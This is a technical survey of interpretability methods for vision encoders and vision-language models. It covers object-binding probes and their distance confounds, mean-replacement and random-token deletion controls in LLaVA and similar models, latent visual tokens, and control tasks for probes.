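Patches on the same object tend to be close together, so a probe that only estimated the distance between two patches could do well without any information about objects. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) used the same kind of probe to study how the result depends on distance.

Singal trained on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs from each image, which removes the advantage of always answering "different". Singal measured performance with the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The AUC equals the probability that a random same-object pair gets a higher score than a random different-object pair, and it doesn't depend on the cutoff between "same" and "different". Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 whatever the proportion of same-object to different-object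 pairs.

Neither step removes the influence of distance, so Singal also matched pairs. To compare two conditions without the effect of a third variable, such as distance or object size, one sorts the pairs into bins by that variable, calculates the difference $\Delta_b$ within each bin, and takes a weighted average:

$$\Delta = \sum_b w_b\, \Delta_b, \qquad \sum_b w_b = 1$$

After matching on object size, patches on partly hidden objects bound 0.3 points better than patches on fully visible ones in DINOv3 and 1.3 points worse in DINOv2. Without matching, they seemed to bind 8 to 10 points better, but partly hidden objects in ADE20K also tend to be larger and nearer the centre.

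To measure the effect of distance, Singal took only same-object pairs, kept object size within a fixed range and recorded the probability that the probe gave to "same object". It fell with distance approximately as

$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

where $d$ is the distance in patches, $\lambda$ sets how quickly the probability falls and $c$ is the level it approaches. For DINOv3 on COCO, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart, with $\lambda \approx 5.5$ and $c \approx 0.43$. The part that depends on distance therefore halves about every 3.8 patches. CLIP gave similar values, $\lambda \approx 7.6$ and $c \approx 0.42$. With MAE, the AUC was only 0.54, so there was almost no signal whose decay could be measured.

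Distance also explains much of the apparent effect of object size. On ADE20K, accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for those of 64 or more. But at equal distances, object size made little difference. In DINOv3, the average probability was 0.74 in every size range for patches less than 3 apart, and 0.54 to 0.59 for patches 10 to 15 apart.

### Interpreting the decay

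Singal concedes that the decay is "close to expected", because neighbouring patches have similar tokens, and attaches no special meaning to its exponential form. Singal's argument relies instead on the level $c$, the probe's tendency to confuse objects of the same class, and the presence of both in COCO as well as ADE20K.

The level $c$ is hard to interpret because the curves include only same-object pairs. Singal describes it as far above chance at some layers, but chance is not a fixed number here, so $c$ should be compared with the probability that the probe gives to *different-object* pairs at the same distance. If distant pairs on different objects also averaged 0.43, the probe couldn't separate the two kinds of pair at that distance, whereas an average of 0.20 would mean that its output was still informative.

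The decay could also come from how Singal trained the probe. Singal balanced the training pairs within each image but doesn't describe matching them on distance. Suppose the content of two tokens triples the odds that they belong to the same object, regardless of distance. If 70% of nearby training pairs are same-object pairs, a probe that combines content and distance should give odds of $3 \times 0.7/0.3 = 7$, or a probability of 0.88. If only 30% of distant training pairs are same-object pairs, the odds are $3 \times 0.3/0.7 = 1.3$, and the probability falls to 0.56, even though the tokens' content is equally strong evidence at both distances.

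Singal found the decay with three families of probe and concluded that it is a property of the representation. But if all three learned from the same kind of training pairs, they could all have learned to use distance in this way. An experimenter could test this explanation by training on distance-matched pairs or by reporting the AUC separately for each distance.

For a second argument, Singal compared pairs of different objects that share a class, such as two dogs, with pairs that don't, such as a dog and a chair. The correct answer is "different" in both cases, but the probe gave it less often when the objects shared a class. The gap was 13.5 points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. When Singal pooled the measurements, it was 12.6 points after matching on distance and 13.1 after matching on size.

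Two dogs also look more alike than a dog and a chair, so Singal compared the probe with a feature-similarity baseline. This classifier labels two tokens "same" if their cosine similarity is above the cutoff that gave the best balanced accuracy. The baseline's same-class gap was 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3. Raw similarity therefore accounts for less than half of the probe's gap.

A larger gap, however, means that the probe merges separate objects of the same class more often, relative to its errors on other objects. The probe therefore relies partly on class information, and the larger gap is not a sign of better binding. The comparison also depends on how well each classifier does overall. A classifier that answered at random would have no gap, so the baseline's smaller gap could partly reflect weaker performance.

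### Same category and same offset

*Objects as Addresses* (2026) describes a test that rules out both distance and category as clues. Each image contains at least two objects of the same category, such as two zebras. The patches in a positive pair lie on the same zebra, and those in a negative pair lie on different zebras. The test uses equal numbers of positive and negative pairs at every offset. For example, of the pairs whose patches are three rows and one column apart, half are positive and half are negative.

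On COCO, distance alone separated same-category pairs with an AUC of 0.79 before this matching and at chance level afterwards. A probe could therefore reach an AUC of around 0.8 on unmatched pairs without any information about the objects themselves, so such a score is weak evidence of binding.

On the matched pairs, the cosine similarity of whole tokens gave AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight encoders. Comparing queries, keys or attention weights inside selected attention heads did better. The best such comparison in each encoder reached an AUC between 0.62 and 0.81 on new images from Pascal VOC, another set of labelled photographs. Cosine similarity can miss information that a trained quadratic probe would find, so these results do not contradict those of Li and colleagues. A direct test would apply the quadratic probe to the matched pairs.

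Matching on offset stops the distance between two patches from revealing whether they belong to the same object, but it leaves position in the tokens. Li and colleagues prove that a self-attention layer gives identical outputs for two patches with identical content and identical position codes, so an encoder can tell two identical cars apart only by using position. A control for this property should therefore keep the position codes, because removing them would remove part of what makes binding possible.

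Encoders rank differently in the four tests. The table gives accuracies for the first and third and AUCs for the other two.

| Encoder | ADE20K, unmatched pairs (Large) | COCO, unmatched pairs (Large) | Two identical blobs (Base) | VOC, matched pairs, attention weights (Base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2% | not tested | 98.7% | 0.80 |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 0.85 | 91.3% | 0.78 |
| MAE | 76.3% | 0.54 | 99.0% | 0.81 |
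| ImageNet classifier | 84.2% | not tested | 95.5% | 0.65 |

MAE ranks last in the two tests with ordinary unmatched pairs and first in the other two. The tests also differ in encoder size, layer and method, so the table doesn't show which difference explains the change in MAE's rank. MAE's low score on ADE20K is still a useful check that the procedure can fail, but it is poor evidence that MAE's training doesn't produce binding.

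### Shuffling the binding vectors

A successful probe shows that the tokens contain information, but not that the encoder uses it. Li and colleagues looked for evidence of use in the attention weights. For an image with two identical cars and a boat, the weights in the middle layers correlated at 0.16 and 0.20 with the probe's scores from the previous layer. Distance could contribute to these correlations, since nearby patches may attend to each other more and are also more likely to lie on the same object.

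They also altered the tokens. They projected each token at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large onto the directions that the quadratic probe uses, and call the result the token's binding vector. In one experiment, they shuffled these vectors among the patches of an image, so that a patch on a dog might receive the vector of a patch on a chair. In the other, they moved each patch's binding vector $b_i$ toward the mean vector $\bar{b}$ of its object:

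$$\tilde{b}_i = (1-\alpha)\,\bar{b} + \alpha\, b_i$$

With $\alpha = 1$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = 0$ every patch on an object has the same binding vector. They then retrained linear classifiers for both semantic segmentation, which labels each patch with a category, and instance segmentation, which also separates objects of the same category. They also calculated part of DINOv2's training loss for the shuffled vectors, where lower is better.

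| Change to the binding vectors | Semantic segmentation | Instance segmentation | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 44.1% | 35.1% | 0.618 |
| shuffled, ratio 0.5 | 41.0% | 31.4% | 0.659 |
| shuffled, ratio 1 | 39.2% | 28.2% | 0.675 |
| moved halfway to the object's mean | 44.9% | 36.4% | not tested |
| replaced by the object's mean | 43.6% | 37.0% | not tested |

Full shuffling reduced instance segmentation scores by 7.0 points and semantic segmentation scores by 4.9. The drop in semantic segmentation suggests that binding vectors also contain category information, because that task doesn't require knowing which of two dogs a patch belongs to. Singal's same-class gap also suggests this.

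The improvement from using the object's mean is weaker evidence. Li and colleagues used the correct masks to calculate the mean, so the tokens already contained information about the correct segmentation when the classifier received them, much as they contained the object's location in the blank-image test. Even so, instance segmentation improved by only 1.9 points, and semantic segmentation was slightly worse with the full mean than with unchanged tokens.

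The appendix describes no control in which Li and colleagues shuffle an equally large random part of each token. Without one, we can't rule out that any disturbance of that size would reduce segmentation accuracy and raise the loss. Li and colleagues caution that the higher loss doesn't establish a causal link to performance on other tasks.

Controls of this kind already exist for text models. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) compares removing the directions that encode a property with removing the same number of random directions. If removing random directions reduces performance as much, the experiment provides no evidence that the model uses the property.

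Comparing against the removal of random directions can change the conclusion. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated such an experiment on the language model BERT. Removing information about grammatical dependencies with the original method reduced accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 8.7%. Removing equally many random directions reduced it to 4.7%, so this comparison does not support the claim that the dependency information matters. A more precise method, which removed only 41 directions, does support the claim, because accuracy was 79.5% after removing the dependency information and 94.0% after removing random directions.

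An equal number of random directions might be too weak a control for binding vectors. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random set of $k$ directions accounts for an average of $k/d$ of a vector's squared length. For 50 directions in DINOv2-Large, where $d = 1{,}024$, that is about 5%. If the probe's directions accounted for 20%, shuffling them would change the tokens more than shuffling random directions would, regardless of what information they held. A fair control would match the size of the change as well as the number of directions.

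In 215 scenes with several people, *Objects as Addresses* edits one attention head's query for a patch on person A. It replaces the part of the query that determines where in the image the head attends with the same part from a patch on person B. Attention to B minus attention to A rises from −0.50 to +0.22. As a control for size, random changes of the same length that leave this part of the query alone give −0.49, so the effect depends on the direction of the change and not just its size. The effect is mostly limited to the edited head, since later heads still attend more to person A.

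The experiment by Li and colleagues could add further controls by restricting which patches swap binding vectors. If the vectors mainly identify an object, shuffling them among patches of the same object should do little harm. Shuffling them between objects of the same category would preserve most information about category but mix up the individual objects, so it should harm instance segmentation much more than semantic segmentation.

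## Deleting object tokens and random tokens in vision-language models

Deletion experiments test whether a model uses the information that a probe can find in its tokens. The experimenter removes the content of some tokens and checks whether the model's answers get worse. Most of these experiments use vision-language models.

Deletion experiments use average and random tokens differently than probing studies do. The experimenter replaces the deleted content with an average token. As a control, the experimenter deletes the same number of randomly chosen tokens to measure how much damage any deletion of that size would do.

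### How image tokens enter a language model

Many vision-language models connect an image encoder to an existing language model through a small trained network called an adapter. A language model works on a sequence of vectors, normally one for each word or part of a word. The adapter $A$ turns each image token $x_i$ into a vector of the same length as the word vectors $t_j$, and the language model receives both in one sequence:

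$$[\,A(x_1), \ldots, A(x_N),\ t_1, \ldots, t_M\,]$$

In LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in most of the experiments below, a CLIP encoder divides the image into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, so $N = 576$. The adapter processes each token separately, so each vector still corresponds to one patch. The image tokens come before the question, and attention in the language model only reaches backwards, so information can pass from the image tokens to the question but not the other way.

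Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, deleted tokens between the adapter and the language model. Let $e_i$ be the adapter's output for patch $i$, and let $s_i$ be 1 if the experimenter deletes that patch's token and 0 if not. In place of $e_i$, the language model receives

$$(1 - s_i)\,e_i + s_i\,\bar{e}$$

Here $\bar{e}$ is the mean replacement token, the average of all the image tokens from 50,000 ImageNet photographs. By this stage the encoder has mixed information between tokens, so replacing a dog's tokens leaves in place any information about the dog that attention has copied to the grass tokens.

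### Why the replacement is an average

Zeros would be simpler, but a language model never receives an all-zero image token in training. If its answers got worse, the cause could be the strange input and not the missing information. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, measured how large this effect can be in an image encoder. They replaced the four registers of a small DINOv3 after every layer and tested the encoder's output on two tasks:

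| Registers replaced by | Image classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (unchanged) | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| zeros | 25.4 | 47.6 |
| average registers | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| noise with the same mean and variance | 62.0 | 78.6 |
| registers from other images | 62.0 | 78.6 |

The replacements other than zeros show that the encoder needs something that resembles a register, but not the registers of that particular image. Testing only zeros would have made the registers seem indispensable. Mean replacement can still detect real dependence. When Parodi and colleagues replaced the CLS token with its average, classification accuracy fell to 0.1%, nominal chance for 1,000 categories.

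A mean replacement token also has weaknesses. Neo and colleagues chose it partly to preserve the norm of the image tokens, but averaging shortens vectors. By the earlier formula for the length of an average, the mean of very many equally long tokens has $\sqrt{c}$ times their length, where $c$ is their average cosine similarity. With $c = 0.25$, the replacement is half as long as a real token. It is also the same at every position, so deleting an object leaves a block of identical vectors in the object's shape, which can itself reveal information, as with the masks discussed earlier.

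An alternative is to take the replacements from an altered copy of the same image. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) blacked out everything except the objects that a question mentioned, encoded both versions and combined their tokens, so that each replacement came from the right position. They tested Qwen2.5-VL on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about which objects an image contains. Taking the background tokens from the blacked-out copy raised the score from 78.7 to 81.5. Deleting tokens can therefore improve answers, presumably by removing distractions. They also tried removing the irrelevant tokens from the sequence. On POPE, this helped more than blacking out the background of the image. It helped less on CV-Bench, which has more spatial questions, perhaps because it disrupted the grid layout.

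### Small objects in LLaVA

Neo and colleagues used COCO images with fewer than four annotated objects, one of which was small and the only one of its kind. Models can often guess such an object from its surroundings. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), for instance, reports that vision-language models find hints in the background when the object is masked. To exclude these cases, Neo and colleagues covered the object with noise and kept only the 4,318 images in which the model identified it before the noise was added but not after.

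They chose the tokens to delete in five ways:

- the object's own tokens
- the object's tokens plus one or two rings of neighbouring tokens
- register tokens, their name for patch tokens with unusually high norms
- random tokens
- high-gradient tokens, which are those with the most influence on the answer "Yes" when the model is asked if the object is present, according to an attribution method called integrated gradients.

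They then checked whether the model still named the object when describing the image, answered "Yes" when asked if it was there, and correctly answered a specific question such as "What is on the bed?" The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that LLaVA-1.5 no longer gave after the deletion.

| Deleted tokens | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Specific question |
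|---|---|---|---|---|
| object | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| object and one ring | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| object and two rings | 60 | 76.9 | 64.1 | 92.2 |
| register | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0 | 3.3 |
| high-gradient | 40 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| random | 10 | 4.9 | 0 | 0 |
| random | 40 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| random | 60 | 7.3 | 0 | 1.1 |
| random | 250 | 24.4 | 0 | 16.7 |

Deleting an object's tokens and one ring of neighbours does far more damage than deleting 40 random tokens. Even deleting 250 random tokens, 43% of the image, does less damage than deleting the 13 tokens on the object. The register result is weaker evidence because it involves only three tokens per image, but it suggests that LLaVA doesn't rely on high-norm tokens to identify small objects.

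The sample for LLaVA-1.5 seems to be much smaller than 4,318. Every percentage for descriptions and yes/no questions is a multiple of 1/39, or of 1/41 in the random rows, which suggests about 40 images. The 33.3% for descriptions would then have a margin of error of about 15 points, and the first three random rows would differ by only one or two images. The difference between deleting object tokens and deleting random tokens is too large to be sampling error, and it also appears in a second model, LLaVA-Phi, whose yes/no percentages fit a sample of 488. LLaVA-Phi lost 86.5% of its correct yes/no answers when the object tokens and one ring of tokens around them were deleted, and none when 40 random tokens were deleted.

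Neo and colleagues conclude that information about an object is highly localised at its own position, but the most likely explanation of their results is that the encoder also copies some of it into other tokens. They kept only images in which the model failed when noise hid the object's pixels. When they instead deleted the object's tokens after encoding, the model still named the object in two thirds of these images. Scene context can't easily explain the difference, because the surroundings were the same in both cases. Much of the copied information must be close to the object, because deleting one extra ring of tokens around it more than doubles the loss in accuracy. The noise might also have confused the model in some images, which would weaken the evidence for copying.

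### Locating objects and removing them from the picture

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* extends the method from naming objects to locating them. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig asked models either to list the objects in an image or to give the coordinates of a box around one of them. They counted a box as a success if it overlapped enough with the correct one, and averaged the success rates over three overlap thresholds.

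To exclude guessing from context, the study used a more natural control than noise. An inpainting program removed the object and filled the gap with plausible background. When asked whether the removed object was present, the three models still guessed yes in 56–70% of cases. When asked to list all objects, they included it in 27–45%.

For the deletion experiment, Schaumlöffel and colleagues kept only objects that all three models identified in the original image and missed in the inpainted version. This left 2,248 of 6,403 objects, so the results apply to objects for which visual evidence matters, not to COCO objects in general. The filter presumably used the yes/no question, because LLaVA-7B lists only 58.1% of the remaining objects even with all tokens intact.

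The table gives accuracies for LLaVA-7B and InternVL-3.5, a newer model. The percentages of deleted tokens are for LLaVA. InternVL processes a small version of the whole image as well as detailed tiles, and its object deletions covered 13% of the tokens in the small version and 10% in the tiles.

| Deleted tokens | LLaVA-7B, locating | LLaVA-7B, listing | InternVL, locating | InternVL, listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
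| none | 35.3 | 58.1 | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| object without its outer ring (3%) | 31.7 | 55.3 | 72.4 | 81.9 |
| object (8%) | 5.9 | 19.4 | 11.3 | 33.2 |
| object and one ring (14%) | 0.7 | 11.3 | 3.8 | 23.7 |
| random 8% | 35.1 | 56.6 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| random 16% | 33.7 | 56.4 | 70.5 | 83.0 |
| random 48% | 25.7 | 54.8 | 59.0 | 81.7 |

The random-token figures are averages over three draws. The pattern was the same on photographs from Pascal VOC. Deleting the object's tokens lowered LLaVA-7B's localization accuracy from 52.4% to 9.5%, while deleting the same number of random tokens lowered it to 50.4%.

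Inpainting an object before encoding removes its pixels and everything the encoder would have spread from them to other tokens, whereas deleting its tokens after encoding removes only what is stored at the object's position. LLaVA-7B still listed 19.4% of objects after deletion, although the filter had excluded objects that could be inferred from context alone. This again suggests that other tokens held some information about the object.

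### Shuffled and copied object tokens

Deleting an object's tokens removes both their content and their arrangement. To separate the two, Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled the tokens within the object's mask, which keeps the content but scrambles the arrangement. In another test, they shuffled all the image's tokens.

| Shuffled tokens | LLaVA-7B, locating | LLaVA-13B, locating | InternVL, locating |
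|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.3 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| within the object | 35.3 | 45.2 | 37.7 |
| whole image | 1.9 | 0.3 | 4.7 |

Neither kind of shuffling greatly reduced the models' ability to list objects. LLaVA-7B listed slightly more objects after a full shuffle, 62.4% compared with 58.1%. These models can therefore identify objects in an image without information about where they are.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues propose that object tokens work as a container, marking out the region by their presence, while their arrangement inside it hardly matters. When they copied random object tokens into the ring around the object, the predicted boxes grew to match. The shuffling results support this account for LLaVA. The paper describes the drop from shuffling within the object as slight, but InternVL lost almost half its accuracy, so arrangement clearly matters for that model.

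### Spatial relations without the object's tokens

If a model can't locate an object, it might still know whether the object is to the left of a chair. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, tested this with 614 photographs of two objects each. The model had to locate the target, locate the reference object, and choose the relation between them from four options. For every object deletion, they also deleted the same number of random tokens, with three draws. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-VL:

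| Deleted tokens | Locating the target | Locating the reference | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84.5 | 86.6 | 96.1 |
| target | 19.6 | 86.3 | 94.8 |
| equally many random | 84.4 | 86.5 | 95.4 |
| target and one ring | 2.6 | 84.7 | 89.7 |
| equally many random | 83.3 | 85.7 | 94.5 |
| reference | 84.3 | 25.6 | 95.8 |
| equally many random | 84.0 | 84.7 | 95.0 |

Without the target's tokens, the model can rarely draw a box around the target, but its accuracy on relation questions falls only from 96.1% to 94.8%. Random deletion is needed to interpret this drop, because deleting random tokens produces a drop about half as large. Deleting the reference object's tokens lowers relation accuracy slightly less than deleting random tokens does.

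Liu and colleagues conclude that the model needs a coarse layout but not precise locations. However, replacing the target's tokens with the mean token leaves a block of identical vectors exactly where the target was. In a picture with only two objects, a block to the left of the chair may be enough to answer "left". Their attention experiment fits this alternative explanation. They blocked the question's attention to the object positions in every layer, which hides the block as well as its content, and performance on relations fell more than when they blocked a matched random set. However, they may have blocked both objects at once, which would lower performance more anyway. Taking the replacement tokens from an inpainted copy of the image would remove the target without leaving a visible block.

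In the same experiment, LLaVA-7B's relation accuracy was 24.8% before any deletion, about nominal chance for four options, so the lack of change after deletion doesn't help answer this question.

### Why scattered tokens make a weak control

Random deletion matches the number of tokens but not their arrangement. An object's tokens form one connected block, while random tokens are scattered, so each deleted token usually has intact neighbours with similar content.

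In a 7 by 7 block of deleted tokens, about 8% of LLaVA's grid, 25 of the 49 tokens have lost all eight of their neighbours. If 8% of tokens are deleted at random instead, the chance that a given deleted token away from the border has lost all eight is $0.08^8$, or about one in 600 million. Even when half the tokens are deleted at random, the chance is only one in 256.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also drew their random tokens from the whole image, including the object. For an object of 46 tokens, deleting 48% of the image at random removes about 22 of the object's tokens. LLaVA-7B still listed 54.8% of objects in that condition, so half of an object's tokens seem to work nearly as well as all of them. Deleting only the tokens inside an object's outer ring also points to redundancy, since the border alone was almost sufficient. Small objects may have influenced that average, though, because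 an object two tokens wide has no tokens inside its outer ring to delete.

Random deletion does more damage because some of the deleted tokens fall on the object, but less because they are scattered. A fairer control would delete a connected block of the same size and shape that doesn't touch the object. This would probably change little for the listing task, where deleting the object lowered LLaVA-7B's score by 39 points and random deletion lowered it by less than 2. It could matter a great deal for spatial relations, where deleting the target and one ring around it lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by only 4.8 points more than scattered deletion did. Some of that gap might come from deleting a solid block of tokens, wherever it is in the image, rather than from deleting the object.

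Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Fungible*, came close to this control by using a second object as the comparison. Their version of LLaVA-1.5 merges the image into 293 region tokens. From a chosen layer of the language model onwards, they blocked attention either to the tokens of the object named in the question or to equally many tokens of another object. They then compared the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the correct answer, which is higher when the model considers that answer less probable:

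$$S(\ell) = \text{average of } \big[\text{NLL}_{\text{named object}}(\ell) - \text{NLL}_{\text{other object}}(\ell)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of layers the model completes before the deletion. They did the same for questions about written text, comparing the words that contain the answer with other words in the image.

| Layers completed | Locating an object | Reading text |
|---|---|---|
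| 8 | 0.105 | 1.52 |
| 14 | 0.063 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.003 | 1.25 |
| 24 | 0.000 | 0.09 |

A difference of 0.105 means that each part of the correct answer is typically about 11% more probable when the other object's tokens are deleted instead of the named object's. After layer 16, the choice of object makes almost no difference. For text, the difference lasts into much later layers. A deletion result therefore depends on the layer and the task, even with a well-matched control.

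The other object also has a drawback as a control, because if someone refers to "the man next to the dog", deleting the dog removes relevant information too. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) solves a similar problem for words by comparing interventions on words that name objects with interventions on equally many randomly chosen words that don't. It found a little spatial information in the tokens next to the object words, so a control set should probably also leave a gap around the object.

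### Information present and information used

A probe tests whether information is present in a token, while deletion tests whether the model's performance depends on that token. Their results can differ because a token may hold information that the model never uses. For example, Parodi and colleagues could decode an image's category from single registers, but replacing all the registers with averages left classification unchanged.

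LLaVA's late layers may be another example. Neo and colleagues applied the language model's output stage to image tokens at intermediate layers to see which word each token would produce. For large objects, the correct name appeared at 23.7% of the object's positions in the best layer, on average about layer 26. By that layer, according to Fu and colleagues, the model no longer depends on those tokens to locate objects. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and Fu and colleagues had trained their version of LLaVA further.

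Deletion can also make information look unimportant when the model does use it, if there is a second copy. InternVL, for example, receives both a view of the whole image and detailed tiles. Deleting an object from the whole-image view lowered listing accuracy by 9.5 points, and deleting it from the tiles lowered it by 6.6, but deleting it from both lowered it by 50.1.

Neo and colleagues blocked attention in all layers from the final position, where the model produces its answer, to the object tokens and the ring around them. LLaVA kept 67% of its correct answers to specific questions. When they deleted the same tokens instead, it kept only 13%. Much of the information must therefore reach the answer through other tokens.

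Restoring information is a useful complement to deleting it. Schaumlöffel and colleagues ran a model on an inpainted image but copied in the output of one attention head from the run with the original image. They measured the share of the lost performance that came back:

$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{removed}} - P_{\text{restored}}}{P_{\text{removed}} - P_{\text{original}}}$$

$P$ is perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. If perplexity is 2 with the object, 6 without it and 5 after the copy, the head reverses a quarter of the increase. Most heads reversed almost none of the increase. In LLaVA, the few that reversed more were mainly in layers 11 to 16.

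Models that generate their own visual tokens most clearly show the difference between information being present in a token and the model using it. Before answering, these models produce a few vectors called latent tokens, which are meant to work like a mental image, such as a close-up of the relevant part of the picture. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, replaced the latent tokens in four such models. The table gives accuracies for three of them on questions similar to their training data. The last column is for a version of LanteRn that the researchers trained on images with the relevant region masked.

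| Latent tokens | LVR | LanteRn | Monet | LanteRn, masked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model's own | 73 | 78 | 76 | – |
| from an unrelated image | 73 | 78 | 75 | 61 |
| noise | 74 | 80 | 71 | 59 |
| zeros | 76 | 79 | 41 | 59 |
| left out | 78 | 79 | 78 | – |
| from the correct close-up | 77 | 79 | 77 | 75 |

Replacing the latent tokens with tokens from an unrelated image changed accuracy by at most one point in these three models. Replacing Monet's latent tokens with zeros lowered accuracy from 76% to 41%, but removing them altogether did no harm, which matches the lesson from the DINOv3 registers. Across six model versions and three benchmarks, every model had at least one replacement that was not significantly worse than its own latent tokens.

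Latent tokens from the correct close-up contain the relevant information, but they barely helped either. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) attributes this to a bypass, since the model can still get the same information from the original image tokens. When Viveiros and colleagues masked the relevant region of the image to close this bypass, the content of the latent tokens mattered, with 75% accuracy for the correct close-up and 61% for an unrelated image.

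Latent tokens can also help for reasons unrelated to their content. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) attributes most of their benefit in another model to the markers around them, the answer format and the way they redirect attention. *Ablate-to-Validate* (2026) therefore proposes a wider set of replacements, including one that repeats the first latent token at every position, which preserves the number of tokens but removes their variety.

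Viveiros and colleagues also trained LanteRn on puzzles about rotating Tetris-like shapes, where the latent tokens should show the rotated shape. Accuracy was 86% with latent tokens made from the correct picture and about 25%, which is nominal chance, with noise or zeros, so the model had learned to use the latent tokens. It reached only 33% with the ones it generated itself, which were nearly identical from one puzzle to the next (average cosine similarity 0.98). On the puzzles, then, the model failed to produce useful information, whereas on the ordinary questions it had ignored it.

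## Random labels and untrained encoders

Some of a probe's accuracy may come from memorisation, and some from the encoder's architecture rather than anything the encoder learned. A control task tests for memorisation by replacing the real labels with random ones. An untrained-encoder baseline tests for the effect of architecture by replacing the encoder with a copy whose weights are random. Neither control changes which token the probe receives.

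### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. The real task was to assign each word one of 45 grammatical tags, such as "singular noun". For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. For example, "run" might be tagged as an adjective in every sentence, whether it was used as a verb or a noun.

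Because the tags are random, information about grammar doesn't help. But the tags are also fixed, so a probe that memorises the tag of "run" in training can apply it to new sentences. The highest possible accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus some lucky guesses on the rest. Hewitt and Liang define

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

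The table gives their results in percent for ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 on the random ones, so the small gain on the real task could come from the probe's greater capacity. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowers accuracy on the real tags and reduces memorisation of the random ones by 12 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training and was the most popular way of restraining probes, left the one-layer probe's selectivity at 4.1.

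Low selectivity doesn't always count against a probe. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the probe with one hidden layer had a selectivity of −0.7 but was more accurate than a simpler bilinear probe (92.3% versus 89.0%). Hewitt and Liang conclude that the simpler probe can't extract some information about sentence structure.

### Can only the probe learn a control task?

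Hewitt and Liang state that, by construction, only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) dispute this in *Probing via Prompting*. They compared three probes of the language model GPT-2 on a control task of the same kind. Two were ordinary classifiers. For the third, prompting, they trained a series of vectors to place before the text so that GPT-2 itself output the tag. They then repeated the test after giving GPT-2 random weights.

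| Probe | Real tags, pretrained | Random tags, pretrained | Random tags, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 7.7 |
| multilayer | 94.0 | 69.6 | 45.7 |
| linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 35.8 |

Replacing the encoder's trained weights with random ones lowered control-task accuracy by 13 to 67 points, so this accuracy depends on the encoder as well as the probe. Prompting ranks last of the three methods by selectivity, but it seems to learn very little without GPT-2's trained weights. On the untrained model, it reached only 13.1% accuracy on the real tags, barely above the majority-class rate of 12.6%.

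No encoder contains the random pairing of words and tags, so the probe has to learn it. The probe must also identify each word from its vector, which is easier with some encoders than others. In Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers, ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy than the first (96.6% and 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 and 26.0). They attribute this to word identity being harder to extract from the second layer. Control accuracy therefore measures how easily a particular probe can memorise labels from a particular encoder's vectors. Selectivity can be compared directly between two probes on the same encoder, but a difference between encoders reflects both memorisation and differences in the vectors.

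### The information-theoretic critique

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raise a more basic objection. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which a representation $R$ reduces uncertainty about a label $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

The encoder computes $R$ from the input $S$, and computation can't add information about the label $T$, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. If different inputs always produce different representations, one could in principle reconstruct $S$ from $R$, so $R$ contains exactly as much information about the label as $S$ does. We would then learn something about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the encoder.

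The same framework gives a reason to prefer powerful probes. If $H_q(T \mid R)$ is a probe's average loss on new data, then

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

and the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate. Pimentel and colleagues also point out that the ideal model for a control task is a lookup table, which returns the tag seen in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise badly, and they see no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning words is part of learning a language.

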